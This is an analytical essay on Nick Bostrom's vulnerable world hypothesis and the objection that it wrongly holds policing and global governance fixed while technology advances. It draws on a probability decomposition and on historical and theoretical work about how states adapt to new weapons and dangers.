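# Does governance adapt to dangerous technology? The objection that the vulnerable world hypothesis holds institutions fixed

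## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis say about policing and global governance?

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that at some level of technological development civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it acquires far stronger means of policing individuals and coordinating states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the hypothesis its name and standard wording in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019. Much of the public argument since then has concerned surveillance and world government, the remedies he discusses. Critics also dispute the structure of the hypothesis. Bostrom asks what new technology would do to a world with weak institutions, and they reply that institutions do not stay weak while dangers grow. The strength of this fixed-governance objection depends on which institutions Bostrom has in mind and how far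 they would have to change.

### The urn and "easy nukes"

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot put a ball back once it is drawn. He admits that the picture is crude, because the colour of every ball comes as a complete surprise, whereas inventors often have some idea where a line of research leads. He therefore gives the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that people can learn something about a ball before they draw it.

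Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would lead the excluded physicists to guess at the reason. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments would probably find the will to confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informants and execute people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials. Even in this optimistic version, many more cities would be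 destroyed. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build any more.

A calculation in Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) makes an easy route to mass destruction look less far-fetched. At about 5 cents per kilowatt hour, electricity equal in energy to a one-kiloton explosion costs on the order of $50,000. The obstacle to building nuclear weapons is getting the fissile material, not paying for the energy, and nobody could have known in advance that this obstacle would exist. Nielsen also recalls Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and who declared, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. None of this is evidence that an easy route to mass destruction exists, but it does suggest that expert intuition is a poor guide to whether one does.

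### The hypothesis and the default condition

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make its own devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The semi-anarchic default condition is a world with three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. None can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states or protects what they hold in common, least of all where vital security interests are at stake. Third, actors have the usual wide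 range of human motives. Many care a good deal about money, power, status and comfort, and a few, called the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves.

Scholars of international relations generally use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom uses the word more broadly, for a condition that comes in degrees and exists within states as well as between them. Even very well-run states fail to prevent some rapes and murders on their territory. Society survives these failures because one murderer can do only limited harm, but it might not survive if the same person could destroy a city.

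Nielsen remarks that the definition describes a kind of civilization mostly by what it lacks. The default condition includes almost everything short of near-perfect control, so a world could improve its police forces and treaties a great deal and still be in it. A world exits only when its policing or global governance changes enough to end the default condition for the danger in question, and how much change is enough varies with the danger. For the fixed-governance objection, this means that evidence of progress does not by itself answer the hypothesis.

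Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. As a share of humanity, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was gone within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know whether life in the default condition could go badly enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and even people who distrust surveillance might accept more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

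### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate a civilization in the default condition.

| Type | His example | How devastation comes about | Governance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm set off the disaster by using it. | Neither gap directly |
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual can cause it. | Preventive policing |
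| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors, mainly states, can cause devastation and have incentives to do so. | Global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many actors gain from slightly harmful acts whose effects add up to devastation. | Mainly global governance |

In a Type 1 vulnerability, the easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to devastate civilization. If five semi-skilled people can make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons with a year's work, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same work produces a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one successful group is enough, and Bostrom expects civilization to last only a few years. If each attack destroys only one city, the danger depends on how many people attack. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs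 to the apocalyptic residual, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people. Punishment does not deter them, so the police would have to stop them before they acted.

In a Type 2a vulnerability, governments can have reason to cause a catastrophe even if no fanatics are involved. During the Cold War both superpowers came to rely on nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, especially missile submarines. If some technology had made those submarines easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, each side would have had reason to strike first, if only from fear that the other was about to. Better domestic surveillance would not remove this danger, because the danger comes from the governments that run the surveillance. Bostrom thinks it could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states drew on the modern state's ability to tax,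 conscript and spread propaganda.

"Worse global warming" supposes a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that emissions like today's would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Each driver and power station adds a little. Because dangerous concentrations take time to build up, a state can hold polluters to account after they emit and doesn't need to catch them beforehand. The difficulty is getting enough states to adopt and follow the rules. Policing would matter more for a Type 2b danger in which the harmful acts were hard to observe.

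Type 0 fits the scheme least well, because the disaster isn't caused by a gap in policing or coordination. The name refers to "strangelets", bits of exotic matter. In a very unlikely scenario, a physics experiment creates strangelets, which then convert the whole planet into more of the same. A real miscalculation in 1954 makes the idea less outlandish. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Bostrom reserves the label for cases in which the actors would have mistakenly gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly. Stronger institutions might still make people more cautious.

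### Why protection in general needs both gaps filled

A vulnerability opens when somebody makes the dangerous discovery. It closes when technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the damage within bounds, or when society loses the ability to do the damage at all. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. A vulnerable world can still be stabilized, which means that it exits the default condition in a way that prevents catastrophe, so civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a cheap shield against nuclear blasts would close the vulnerability, while a police force that caught every bomb-maker in time would stabilize the world but leave the vulnerability open.

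Bostrom considers four routes to safety and thinks two of them are unpromising as general solutions. Halting technology would mean ending inventive activity nearly everywhere, which he regards as a catastrophe in itself. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, could gain time, but it does not help where defence remains much harder than attack.

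The other weak route is to change what people want. For Type 1, nobody knows how large an apocalyptic residual a future technology would need to cause devastation, so Bostrom spreads the uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual moves it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the chance of devastation falls by 5 to 10 percentage points, in line with his rough figure of 5 or 10 per cent. A shift in the attitudes of a few powerful governments could do more against Type 2a, because fewer people would have to change their minds.

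That leaves policing and global governance, and neither can replace the other. A state that controls everything inside its borders still cannot stop a rival from launching missiles, and an agreement among all governments does little about a lone attacker whom none of them can find. Some dangers require both. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to prevent every release. A state that declined, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would put all the others at risk, and only strong global governance could make it comply. Bostrom concludes that with both, the world could stabilize most vulnerabilities and continue to invent. Narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, cover particular scenarios and may work only for a while.

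The capacities Bostrom asks for are extreme in reliability but fairly narrow in scope. Police would need to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns, and states would need to solve only those coordination problems in which failure means devastation. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a restatement for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, defines global governance as a world order with one decision-making entity. A world government, a dominant power or a highly robust system of cooperation between states could each meet this condition. The last option matters for the fixed-governance objection because it means that institutions resembling existing ones could offer a way out of the vulnerability, provided they become reliable enough.

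### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even in the default condition. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range, with many positions in between.

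Bostrom's argument supplies one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He also gives reasons against them. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government in bad hands might allow no second chance. He does not judge which side is stronger, and he does not recommend, all things considered, that anyone build a surveillance state or a world government. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he complained that people had taken him to advocate the wearable monitor of his "High-tech Panopticon", an imagined system of total surveillance, and described himself as closer to agnostic about where such transparency would lead. He also does not think the critical stage has arrived. In another interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom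 to Gulan*, he placed AI and biotechnology "at least a little bit off" from civilization-destroying vulnerability.

### Warning time and response time

In the "easy nukes" scenario, governments eventually act harshly, but only after the first cities are destroyed. Institutions can adapt too late, so any test of the fixed-governance objection has to compare warning time with response time. Warning time runs from when a danger becomes recognizable to when protection must be working. Response time runs from when people recognize the danger to when effective protection is working.

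Suppose a gauge upstream of a town registers a flood at midnight that will reach the streets at noon, a warning time of twelve hours. The town needs eight hours to build a sandbag wall, which is its response time. If someone reads the gauge at midnight, the wall is up by eight in the morning. If nobody reads it until six in the morning, the wall still takes eight hours and is finished at two in the afternoon, two hours after the water arrives. Protection arrives in time only if the delay before recognition plus the response time does not exceed the warning time.

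All three quantities vary from one technology to another. Denial can delay recognition, and so can secrecy when officials cannot explain a danger without teaching people how to cause it. Response time includes explaining why an arrangement is needed, negotiating it and setting it up, and between states a few holdouts can make this take decades. Bostrom measures the time left from the point where a vulnerability has become clearly visible to everyone. That time can be short, or even negative if protection is already overdue when the last doubters are convinced, so he thinks it unsafe to wait for a danger to become obvious.

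## Does the hypothesis really hold governance fixed?

The fixed-governance objection is that people strengthen institutions as dangers grow, so the world's institutions may no longer be weak by the time a devastating technology arrives. Several critics have made parts of this argument.

1. The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns a world that acquires devastating technology while it is still in the semi-anarchic default condition.
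2. New dangers give people reasons to strengthen policing and global governance, and new technology often gives them the means.
3. So a civilization that reaches the dangerous level of technology will probably have different institutions from today's.
4. What would happen under today's institutions is a guide to what will happen only if institutions change too little or too late.
5. The hypothesis gives no reason to think that they will change too little or too late.
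6. Therefore the hypothesis does not show that devastation is likely, or that anyone needs to build extraordinary policing and global governance in advance.

Anyone who accepts step 2 can easily grant step 3, but step 3 is weaker than it looks, because institutions may change and still fall short of an exit. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to show that institutions will change enough before the danger matures. The conclusion also combines a claim about what will happen with a claim about what people should do, and a reader can accept one without the other.

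### Three meanings of "default"

The strength of the objection depends on what "default" means. Suppose a doctor says that a certain infection kills by default. She may mean that it kills if untreated, which is true even in a hospital that treats every patient. She may be predicting that patients will die because nobody will treat them. Or she may mean that patients die of it under normal care, and that only exceptional treatment would save them. A well-stocked pharmacy is no evidence against the first claim but good evidence against the second. Whether it is evidence against the third depends on whether the ordinary drugs work.

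The vulnerable world hypothesis has the same three readings. On the conditional reading, it means that technology will at some point reach a level at which devastation is extremely likely if the world is still in the default condition. Bostrom's text supports this reading best. His abstract explains "by default" as "unless it has exited" the semi-anarchic condition, and he later describes the hypothesis as conditional on technological development continuing and the default condition persisting. Someone certain that the world will exit that condition in time can therefore accept the hypothesis without contradiction. Fixed governance is then a stipulation, so evidence that institutions change does not refute the hypothesis.

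On the conditional reading, the hypothesis risks being trivial. The definition requires that civilization "sufficiently" exit the default condition. If any exit that prevents devastation is sufficient, the hypothesis comes close to the truism that disaster will strike unless people do enough to prevent it. It avoids this by including a claim about how much is enough. In an informal version, Bostrom writes of "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented degrees" of policing or global governance. A critic can agree that a dangerous technology would call for some response but deny that the response must be so drastic. That would be an objection to the hypothesis itself, but a different one from the fixed-governance objection, which is about whether the response will come.

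On the forecast reading, the hypothesis includes a prediction that institutions will stay roughly as they are while technology advances. This version is easy to refute because any substantial institutional change counts against it. But few people would defend it, and Bostrom himself expects states to get much better at watching their citizens. A more modest forecast, that institutions might change a good deal and still be in the default condition when the danger arrives, is harder to dismiss. To refute it, a critic needs evidence about how fast and how far institutions change, compared with the warning time that a particular danger allows.

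On the ordinary-course reading, "default" means whatever happens without extraordinary effort, including the usual ways societies respond to danger, such as inquiries after accidents, new criminal laws, and treaties that take years to negotiate. The hypothesis would then be that these responses together are not enough to prevent devastation. The objection is strongest on this reading, because if ordinary adaptation would bring the world out of the default condition in time, devastation is not what happens by default and the hypothesis is false.

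The ordinary-course reading requires a way to tell which responses are ordinary. The crackdown in "easy nukes" could be the ordinary behaviour of frightened governments or an extraordinary effort. If a defender of the hypothesis labels every successful response "extraordinary", the hypothesis becomes impossible to refute. One fairer test would count a response as ordinary if states have done something of similar reach before. Conscription and wartime rationing would pass this test, but continuous monitoring of every person on Earth would not. Bostrom's phrase "historically unprecedented" suggests such a test, but he applies it to the degree of policing, not the effort behind it. A society could reach an unprecedented degree of surveillance through small, convenient steps, none of which required extraordinary effort.

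### The missing probability

If the hypothesis is conditional, it cannot by itself tell anyone how likely devastation is. That requires a further quantity, the probability that exit comes too late. The chance of devastation by this route is a product:

P(devastation) = P(vulnerability arises) × P(no exit in time, given that it arises) × P(devastation, given both)

Suppose the chance that a vulnerability arises is 0.5, and the chance of devastation if it arises and exit comes too late is 0.9. The overall chance of devastation then depends on how likely exit is to come too late if a vulnerability arises.

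| Chance that exit comes too late | Chance of devastation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 per cent |
| 0.5 | 22.5 per cent |
| 0.2 | 9 per cent |
| 0.02 | 0.9 per cent |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The 0.9 follows more or less from definitions, because Bostrom defines a Type 1 vulnerability, for example, as a technology that makes devastation extremely likely in the default condition. It could be somewhat lower if a protective invention arrived in time, such as the kind of antidote Tabarrok has in mind in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*. The 0.5 represents Bostrom's view that the truth of the hypothesis is an open question. The chance of a late exit is the part that depends on how institutions behave, and a reader who goes straight from the hypothesis to a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe has implicitly assumed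 that a late exit is certain.

The same omission affects Bostrom's argument for policy, which ties the strength of the reason for more policing and global governance to the probability of the hypothesis alone. By the decomposition, it should also depend on how likely the world is to exit too late without a deliberate early effort, and on how far the effort would reduce that chance. Suppose the effort would halve the chance of exiting too late. It would then cut the risk of devastation by 22.5 percentage points if that chance starts at 1, but by only 4.5 points if it starts at 0.2, with the same loss of privacy and danger of abuse in both cases.

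Even a reduction in risk of 4.5 percentage points is a large benefit. Fifteen per cent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion, so the reduction would save an expected 54 million lives. The objection therefore weakens the policy argument but does not defeat it. Bostrom declines to make the all-things-considered judgement of whether the remaining benefit outweighs the dangers of a surveillance state.

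Readers sometimes attribute a stronger policy conclusion to Bostrom than he draws. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes this complaint, and says Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for something like a pathogen that could kill billions after a single malicious use. That reading is slightly too narrow. Bostrom writes in his summary of policy implications that a general capacity to deal with inventions that democratize mass destruction would require real-time worldwide surveillance, and that in some scenarios the system would have to be in place before the invention. But this describes only what a general capacity would require, and he also lists narrower measures, such as licensing and closer monitoring of DNA synthesis, that would give partial protection.

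Two complications make the objection less comforting than the figure of 9 per cent suggests. The first is that adaptation consists partly of the efforts that the objection seems to make unnecessary. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, discusses the risk that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could cause human extinction. He notes that a sufficiently strong argument for such a risk would probably lead people to act to avert it. Such warnings are one way institutions come to change. If the chance of a late exit is only 0.2 because people heed warnings and build protection early, the 0.2 is not a reason to ignore the warnings. A policy-maker needs to compare the chance of a late exit when people make these efforts with the chance when they don't.

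The other complication is that the hypothesis concerns the whole future of technological development, which might produce several vulnerabilities. With a 0.2 chance of a late exit and a 0.9 chance of devastation after one, civilization has an 82 per cent chance of getting through a single vulnerability. If five arise and the outcomes are independent, its chance of getting through all of them is about 37 per cent. Real outcomes would not be independent. A world that built strong general institutions to meet one danger might be safe from the next, whereas a treaty written for a single weapon would probably do little about a different one. Even someone who thinks that adaptation usually succeeds therefore has a good reason to care, as Bostrom does, about a general ability to stabilize the world.

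### What Bostrom allows to change

The objection is that Bostrom lets technology vary while holding institutions fixed. That would be awkward given his own broad use of "technology", which covers institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines. If technology develops, then institutional designs presumably develop too, so holding governance fixed means holding part of technology fixed.

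A good reply is that the default condition concerns the capacities states have in place, and designing an institution doesn't mean states will adopt it. Diplomats could have an excellent plan for international inspections for decades while governments refused to admit the inspectors. New institutional designs can also make the world harder to govern. Bostrom counts them among the possible black balls, and imagines a "cryptoeconomic" mechanism, a system of digital incentives, that lets criminal enterprises grow much larger or do more damage.

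He also considers the possibility that civilization is getting better at handling black balls over time. He raises it when discussing the timing of inventions, which determines what kind of society receives them. If there is such a trend, he writes, it may be wise to delay the riskiest technologies, or at least not to speed them up. He does not assert that the trend exists. Supporters of the objection often do, and if they are right, the trend is a reason for caution, because improving institutions help only if they have time to improve before the dangerous invention arrives.

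Bostrom does assert one institutional trend, which is that states' capacity to monitor and potentially control their citizens is growing faster and more robustly than global governance, at least in the physical world. He finds the trend less clear in the digital world because of encryption and anonymity tools. He calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Society might move gradually towards near-total transparency without any great shock, through consumer applications, targeted advertising and public demand for the prevention of crimes such as child abuse. Alternatively, states might launch a crash programme after a Type 1 vulnerability became obvious.

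The objection tends to overlook the gradual route to institutional change. In step 2, people strengthen institutions in response to danger. On the gradual route, they do so mostly for convenience and profit, and stronger preventive policing is a by-product. This could bring an exit sooner than a response to danger would. It would also make the chance of a late exit vary widely between vulnerabilities. States that already had dense surveillance might quickly contain a danger from lone attackers, but that surveillance would do nothing to stop two governments from racing to strike first. A single figure for all vulnerabilities, such as 0.2, would therefore be misleading.

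Bostrom comes close to answering the objection directly when he discusses timing. He imagines a reader who would wait for a clear threat, confident that the world would then act quickly. Against this he cites the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. An optimist can reply that a greater danger would have produced the will to act. Bostrom calls this "rather shaky ground" and rightly points out that the properties that make a technology more dangerous can also make agreement harder. If a surprise attack were likely to bring victory, governments would have more reason to want a treaty but also more reason to break it. There is no guarantee that, as the danger grows, the will to cooperate will grow faster than the difficulty of cooperating.

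His argument about policing rests on lead times. A highly reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support. A dangerous result in biology might become usable within days if a blogger explained how anyone could exploit a newly published paper. A state could hardly wait until then to start building the system.

Bostrom gives reasons why institutions may adapt too slowly rather than assuming that they stay fixed, so step 5 of the objection is a fair criticism of the one-sentence hypothesis but not of the paper as a whole. However, his reasons show only that a late exit is possible. He does not estimate how likely it is, and he would need to do so to get from the hypothesis to a claim about how much danger the world is in.

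### Governance before an invention exists

Another objection is that Bostrom pays too little attention to governing invention itself. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that all three features of the default condition are "relevant only post hoc". Policing, global governance and the range of human motives affect what people do with a technology once it exists. In the urn picture, invention is close to random, and Ćirković thinks this makes it semi-anarchic in much the same sense as the world order. He asks why society should wait for dangerous inventions to appear and then restrict access to them, when it could direct technological development from the start. He also suggests that the phrase "technological development continues" is too ambiguous to support a strict inference, presumably because development could continue under very different kinds of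 direction.

The complaint is partly overstated. Ćirković writes that the phrase "technology policy" appears only once in Bostrom's paper, but the phrase also opens the paper's list of policy implications. Bostrom discusses slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and the global governance he describes includes the power to regulate races to develop potential black balls. An international body with that power could act before anyone had invented a black ball.

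Ćirković is right, though, that the definition of the default condition leaves out how a society chooses what to invent. Two worlds could have equally weak police and treaties, while in only one of them research funders and universities steer scientists away from the most dangerous questions. Bostrom's definition would put both worlds in the default condition. In the decomposition, the more careful world's caution lowers the chance that a vulnerability arises but does not change the chance of a late exit. The fixed-governance objection can therefore apply to either chance, and critics who look only for better policing and treaties miss the first. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies to show where the dangerous ones lie. He presents this and his other suggestions as additions to Bostrom's framework, not criticisms of it.

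Ćirković also argues that the membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, and that researchers should ask what experiences bring someone into it. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies have radicalized a significant fraction of the residual. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, the three features of the default condition are not independent, because a state that built total surveillance to catch would-be destroyers, and became tyrannical as a result, could create more of them.

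A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real terrorists, even alongside the scholarship on totalitarianism that Ćirković cites. Bostrom expects that halving the residual would reduce Type 1 risk only a little, and by the same reasoning doubling it would raise that risk only modestly. Tyranny would therefore have to multiply the number of would-be destroyers many times over to cancel the benefit of an effective surveillance system.

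Nielsen sees the central problem of the century as how civilization "co-evolves with science and technology", so his framing allows institutions to change from the beginning. His "recipes for ruin" are simple, inexpensive instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover some if discovery continues under "our existing institutions of technocratic capitalism", but he also believes that people can change those institutions. In his earlier notes on the hypothesis, he describes the market as something society may redesign, and he wants to align liberal values and institutions with the development of protective technology.

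Co-evolution also means that the colour of a ball in Bostrom's urn is not wholly fixed before somebody draws it. Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on its surroundings and on the order in which inventions arrive. A pathogen that devastates one population may be harmless to another that already has immunity, and long-range missiles in the hands of many states would be a different danger if an effective missile shield already existed. Institutions that fund vaccines or defences can turn a black ball grey.

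Nielsen thinks there may be exceptions, which he calls dominant recipes for ruin. These would be extremely hard to defend against in any environment, whatever other technology was available. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He worries more about self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to suppress the lines of research that lead to it. In that case, adapting institutions after the discovery would not help, however quickly it was done.

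### How well do institutions handle extreme dangers?

Some critics trace the neglect of institutions to technological determinism, which in its strong form is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) find "an apparent commitment" to it in the dominant approach to studying existential risk (human extinction and comparable disasters), a broad school of thought in which Bostrom is the leading figure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of scenarios about catastrophic AI, and recommends that their writers pay more attention to how actors and institutions influence the way people take up a technology and what follows.

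The charge is not quite accurate as a description of the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom says only that his principle of slowing dangerous technologies is compatible with plausible forms of determinism, not that determinism is true, and a policy that changes the order of inventions presupposes that people have some influence over them. Cremer and Kemp's alternative is more useful. Researchers on disasters and climate change treat risk as a combination of hazards, exposure to them, a society's vulnerability and its response. Cremer and Kemp accordingly want to know how much a given process raises the likelihood of extinction in a particular state of the world, including that world's "capacity for change". Applying this approach to the hypothesis would mean estimating the chance of a late exit, which Bostrom does not do.

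Their framework also includes a warning for supporters of the objection. A response can itself cause harm, which they call response risk. They apply the idea to the surveillance and policing that Bostrom discusses, which an authoritarian state might take over. A timely exit is therefore not automatically a good outcome. Someone who argues that governments will build whatever surveillance a danger requires has shown that civilization may avoid devastation, but not that people would want to live under the result.

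The objection also assumes that institutions respond to very large dangers roughly as they do to smaller ones. The economist Robin Hanson questions this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias. He worries that existing governance does "especially badly with extreme scenarios", and mentions policy-makers' poor response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. If he is right, a long record of successful rules about car safety and food hygiene is weak evidence about the chance of escaping a vulnerability that threatens civilization. Hanson does not support Bostrom's remedies, however. He thinks unlikely extreme cases are a bad basis for law, and that extreme scenarios calling for more governance are hard to weigh against those calling for less. He tentatively concludes that we should improve the quality of governance, so that society can gain its benefits with fewer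 abuses. One example about nanotechnology does not settle how institutions perform in extreme cases, but it suggests that the relevant record is much shorter than the record of regulation in general.

Adaptation can also weaken the process that produces it. Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, argues that civilization could collapse even if it never draws a black ball, because harmless technologies come to depend on one another. A modern farm needs satellites, microchips, futures markets and remote servers, and a failure in one of these systems can spread to the rest. Companies have too little reason to prevent this, because the most a company can lose is its own existence, while the damage to everyone else may be far greater.

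Manheim accepts the natural reply that small failures prompt repairs, and he grants that firms fix many weaknesses before anything goes wrong. But the repairs make failures rare, and failures prompt engineers to reassess a system and persuade others to pay for the work. During a long quiet period, people can keep adding layers of dependence beyond the point of safety, until they can no longer return to an earlier, simpler technology in time. Preventive policing would not help, since nobody in this scenario intends harm, but he thinks effective global governance could.

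His argument is theoretical. It requires that fragility grow unnoticed in at least one critical system, that the dependence be hard to reverse, and that warning failures be rare. He considers each of these assumptions reasonable but doesn't measure any of them. He also allows that better computer simulation might expose hidden weaknesses more cheaply, so engineers would not have to wait for an accident to find them.

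## Why would institutions grow with the dangers they face?

Anyone who makes the fixed-governance objection has to explain why institutions would strengthen as dangers grow. Some political theorists trace the size and reach of governments to the weapons people can use against one another. Some economists model societies that spend more on safety as they become richer. Tabarrok, who defends Enlightenment values in a reply to Bostrom, relies more on protective inventions than on governments. All of them give reasons to expect some adaptation, but those reasons are weakest when a danger arrives quickly and threatens everybody at once.

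### Weapons and the size of states

The political scientist John Herz thought that a political unit keeps people's loyalty by protecting them, so its form depends on the weapons of the time. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he argued that castles and walled towns sheltered their inhabitants until artillery could break the walls. Rulers of larger territories then fortified their frontiers instead, which made the area inside relatively safe. Herz called this protection the state's "hard shell". Bombers and nuclear missiles can fly over those frontiers, so he inferred that the territorial state was losing the basis of its existence. In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), he argued that the foundations of the state system had changed too much for scholars to interpret international relations in purely traditional terms.

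Herz was right that the shell had opened, but the territorial state did not decline. He retracted some of his earlier ideas in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968). Territorial states have multiplied in the nuclear age, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today. Deterrence is part of the reason, since a government that cannot keep missiles out may still discourage others from firing them. Herz's original argument showed at most that people needed a new form of protection, not that anybody would build one.

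The historical sociologist Charles Tilly described how rulers in early modern Europe did build new institutions as they prepared for war. A ruler who wanted to fight had to tax people to pay soldiers, which required officials, records and courts. He also had to disarm rivals inside his own territory. Subjects resisted, and some won rights or representation in return for paying. In Tilly's account, these preparations for war produced the modern state, though hardly anyone set out to design it. As he wrote in 1975, "war made the state, and the state made war". This supports the fixed-governance objection, because it means institutions can grow in response to danger even if nobody plans them.

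In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney argues that how far government must extend to keep people safe depends on "violence interdependence", roughly how much harm people can do to one another and how quickly. Where armies are weak and far apart, separate governments can live fairly safely without a common authority. Once new weapons bring them within easy reach of each other, the lack of a common authority becomes as dangerous as it would be among neighbours in a lawless town. The area that needs some common government therefore grows with technology, and missiles that cross continents in about half an hour extend it to the whole planet. Deudney favours arrangements in which states bind and check one another, as the American states did before the Civil War, rather than a single world sovereign, who could threaten everyone.

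Alexander Wendt goes further in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He argues that people and groups struggle to be recognized as equals, and that a world of separate armed states cannot settle this struggle because strong states can ignore the claims of weak ones. Groups without recognition fight for it, and as weapons become more destructive, refusing recognition becomes too dangerous even for great powers. Wendt expects this pressure to lead to collective security and then to a world state with a monopoly on legitimate organized violence. In his view, particular events can change how and when that state forms, but not whether it does.

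The weak point in these arguments is the step from needing an institution to having it. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria seized a large part of Poland, where any single member of parliament could paralyse it with a veto. Polish reformers abolished the veto in the constitution of May 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the three powers had divided up the rest of the country. The Poles recognized the danger, understood much of the remedy and adopted it, but they took nineteen years, which was too long. The reform also helped provoke the invasion, because Russia preferred a weak neighbour.

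The American constitution of 1787 is a more encouraging case. Its supporters feared, among other things, that thirteen independent states would fight one another as European states did, and they persuaded those states to give up power before this happened. But the states started from a much better position than rival nuclear powers do, because they had recently fought a war on the same side and already belonged to a confederation. Even so, their union broke down in 1861.

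Even if Wendt is right that a world state is inevitable, it may form after the technology that makes it necessary arrives, and his theory puts no limit on the chance of that. A war that destroyed civilization would also stop the process that he thinks leads to a world state.

### Selection needs survivable failures

Much of the adaptation in Tilly's history worked by elimination. He counted some 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Conquest removed many of the others, and marriages, purchases and treaties removed more. Someone who studies only the states of 1900 will conclude that institutions rose to meet the demands of war, and will miss the roughly nineteen in twenty units that disappeared.

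Selection can produce capable institutions without foresight, but only if many polities have different institutions and a failure destroys or weakens some polities while leaving others standing. The survivors must also keep the institutions that saved them or copy those of more successful neighbours. Suppose a continent has 500 polities, each with a one-in-ten chance of adapting to a new weapon. About 50 adapt, and their institutions can spread across the continent. If all of humanity faces one danger and has only one chance to adapt, the same odds mean a nine-in-ten chance of disaster.

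A state can also learn from a defeat it survives. After Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, Prussia lost about half its territory in the peace settlement. Prussian ministers then rebuilt the army and the administration, and Prussia helped to defeat him in 1813. Other states can learn by watching. Japanese reformers in the 1860s knew what British warships had done to China. Learning is faster than elimination and much less cruel, but it too works only if someone survives to learn.

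Whether selection can help against one of Bostrom's vulnerabilities depends on how the damage spreads. If attackers with easy nuclear bombs destroyed cities one at a time, governments that confiscated the materials early would lose fewer cities, and other governments could copy them. Selection might then bring about an exit, but perhaps only after losses had exceeded Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Selection could not work this way against a pathogen that kills billions after one release, because a country with good police would gain little advantage over others.

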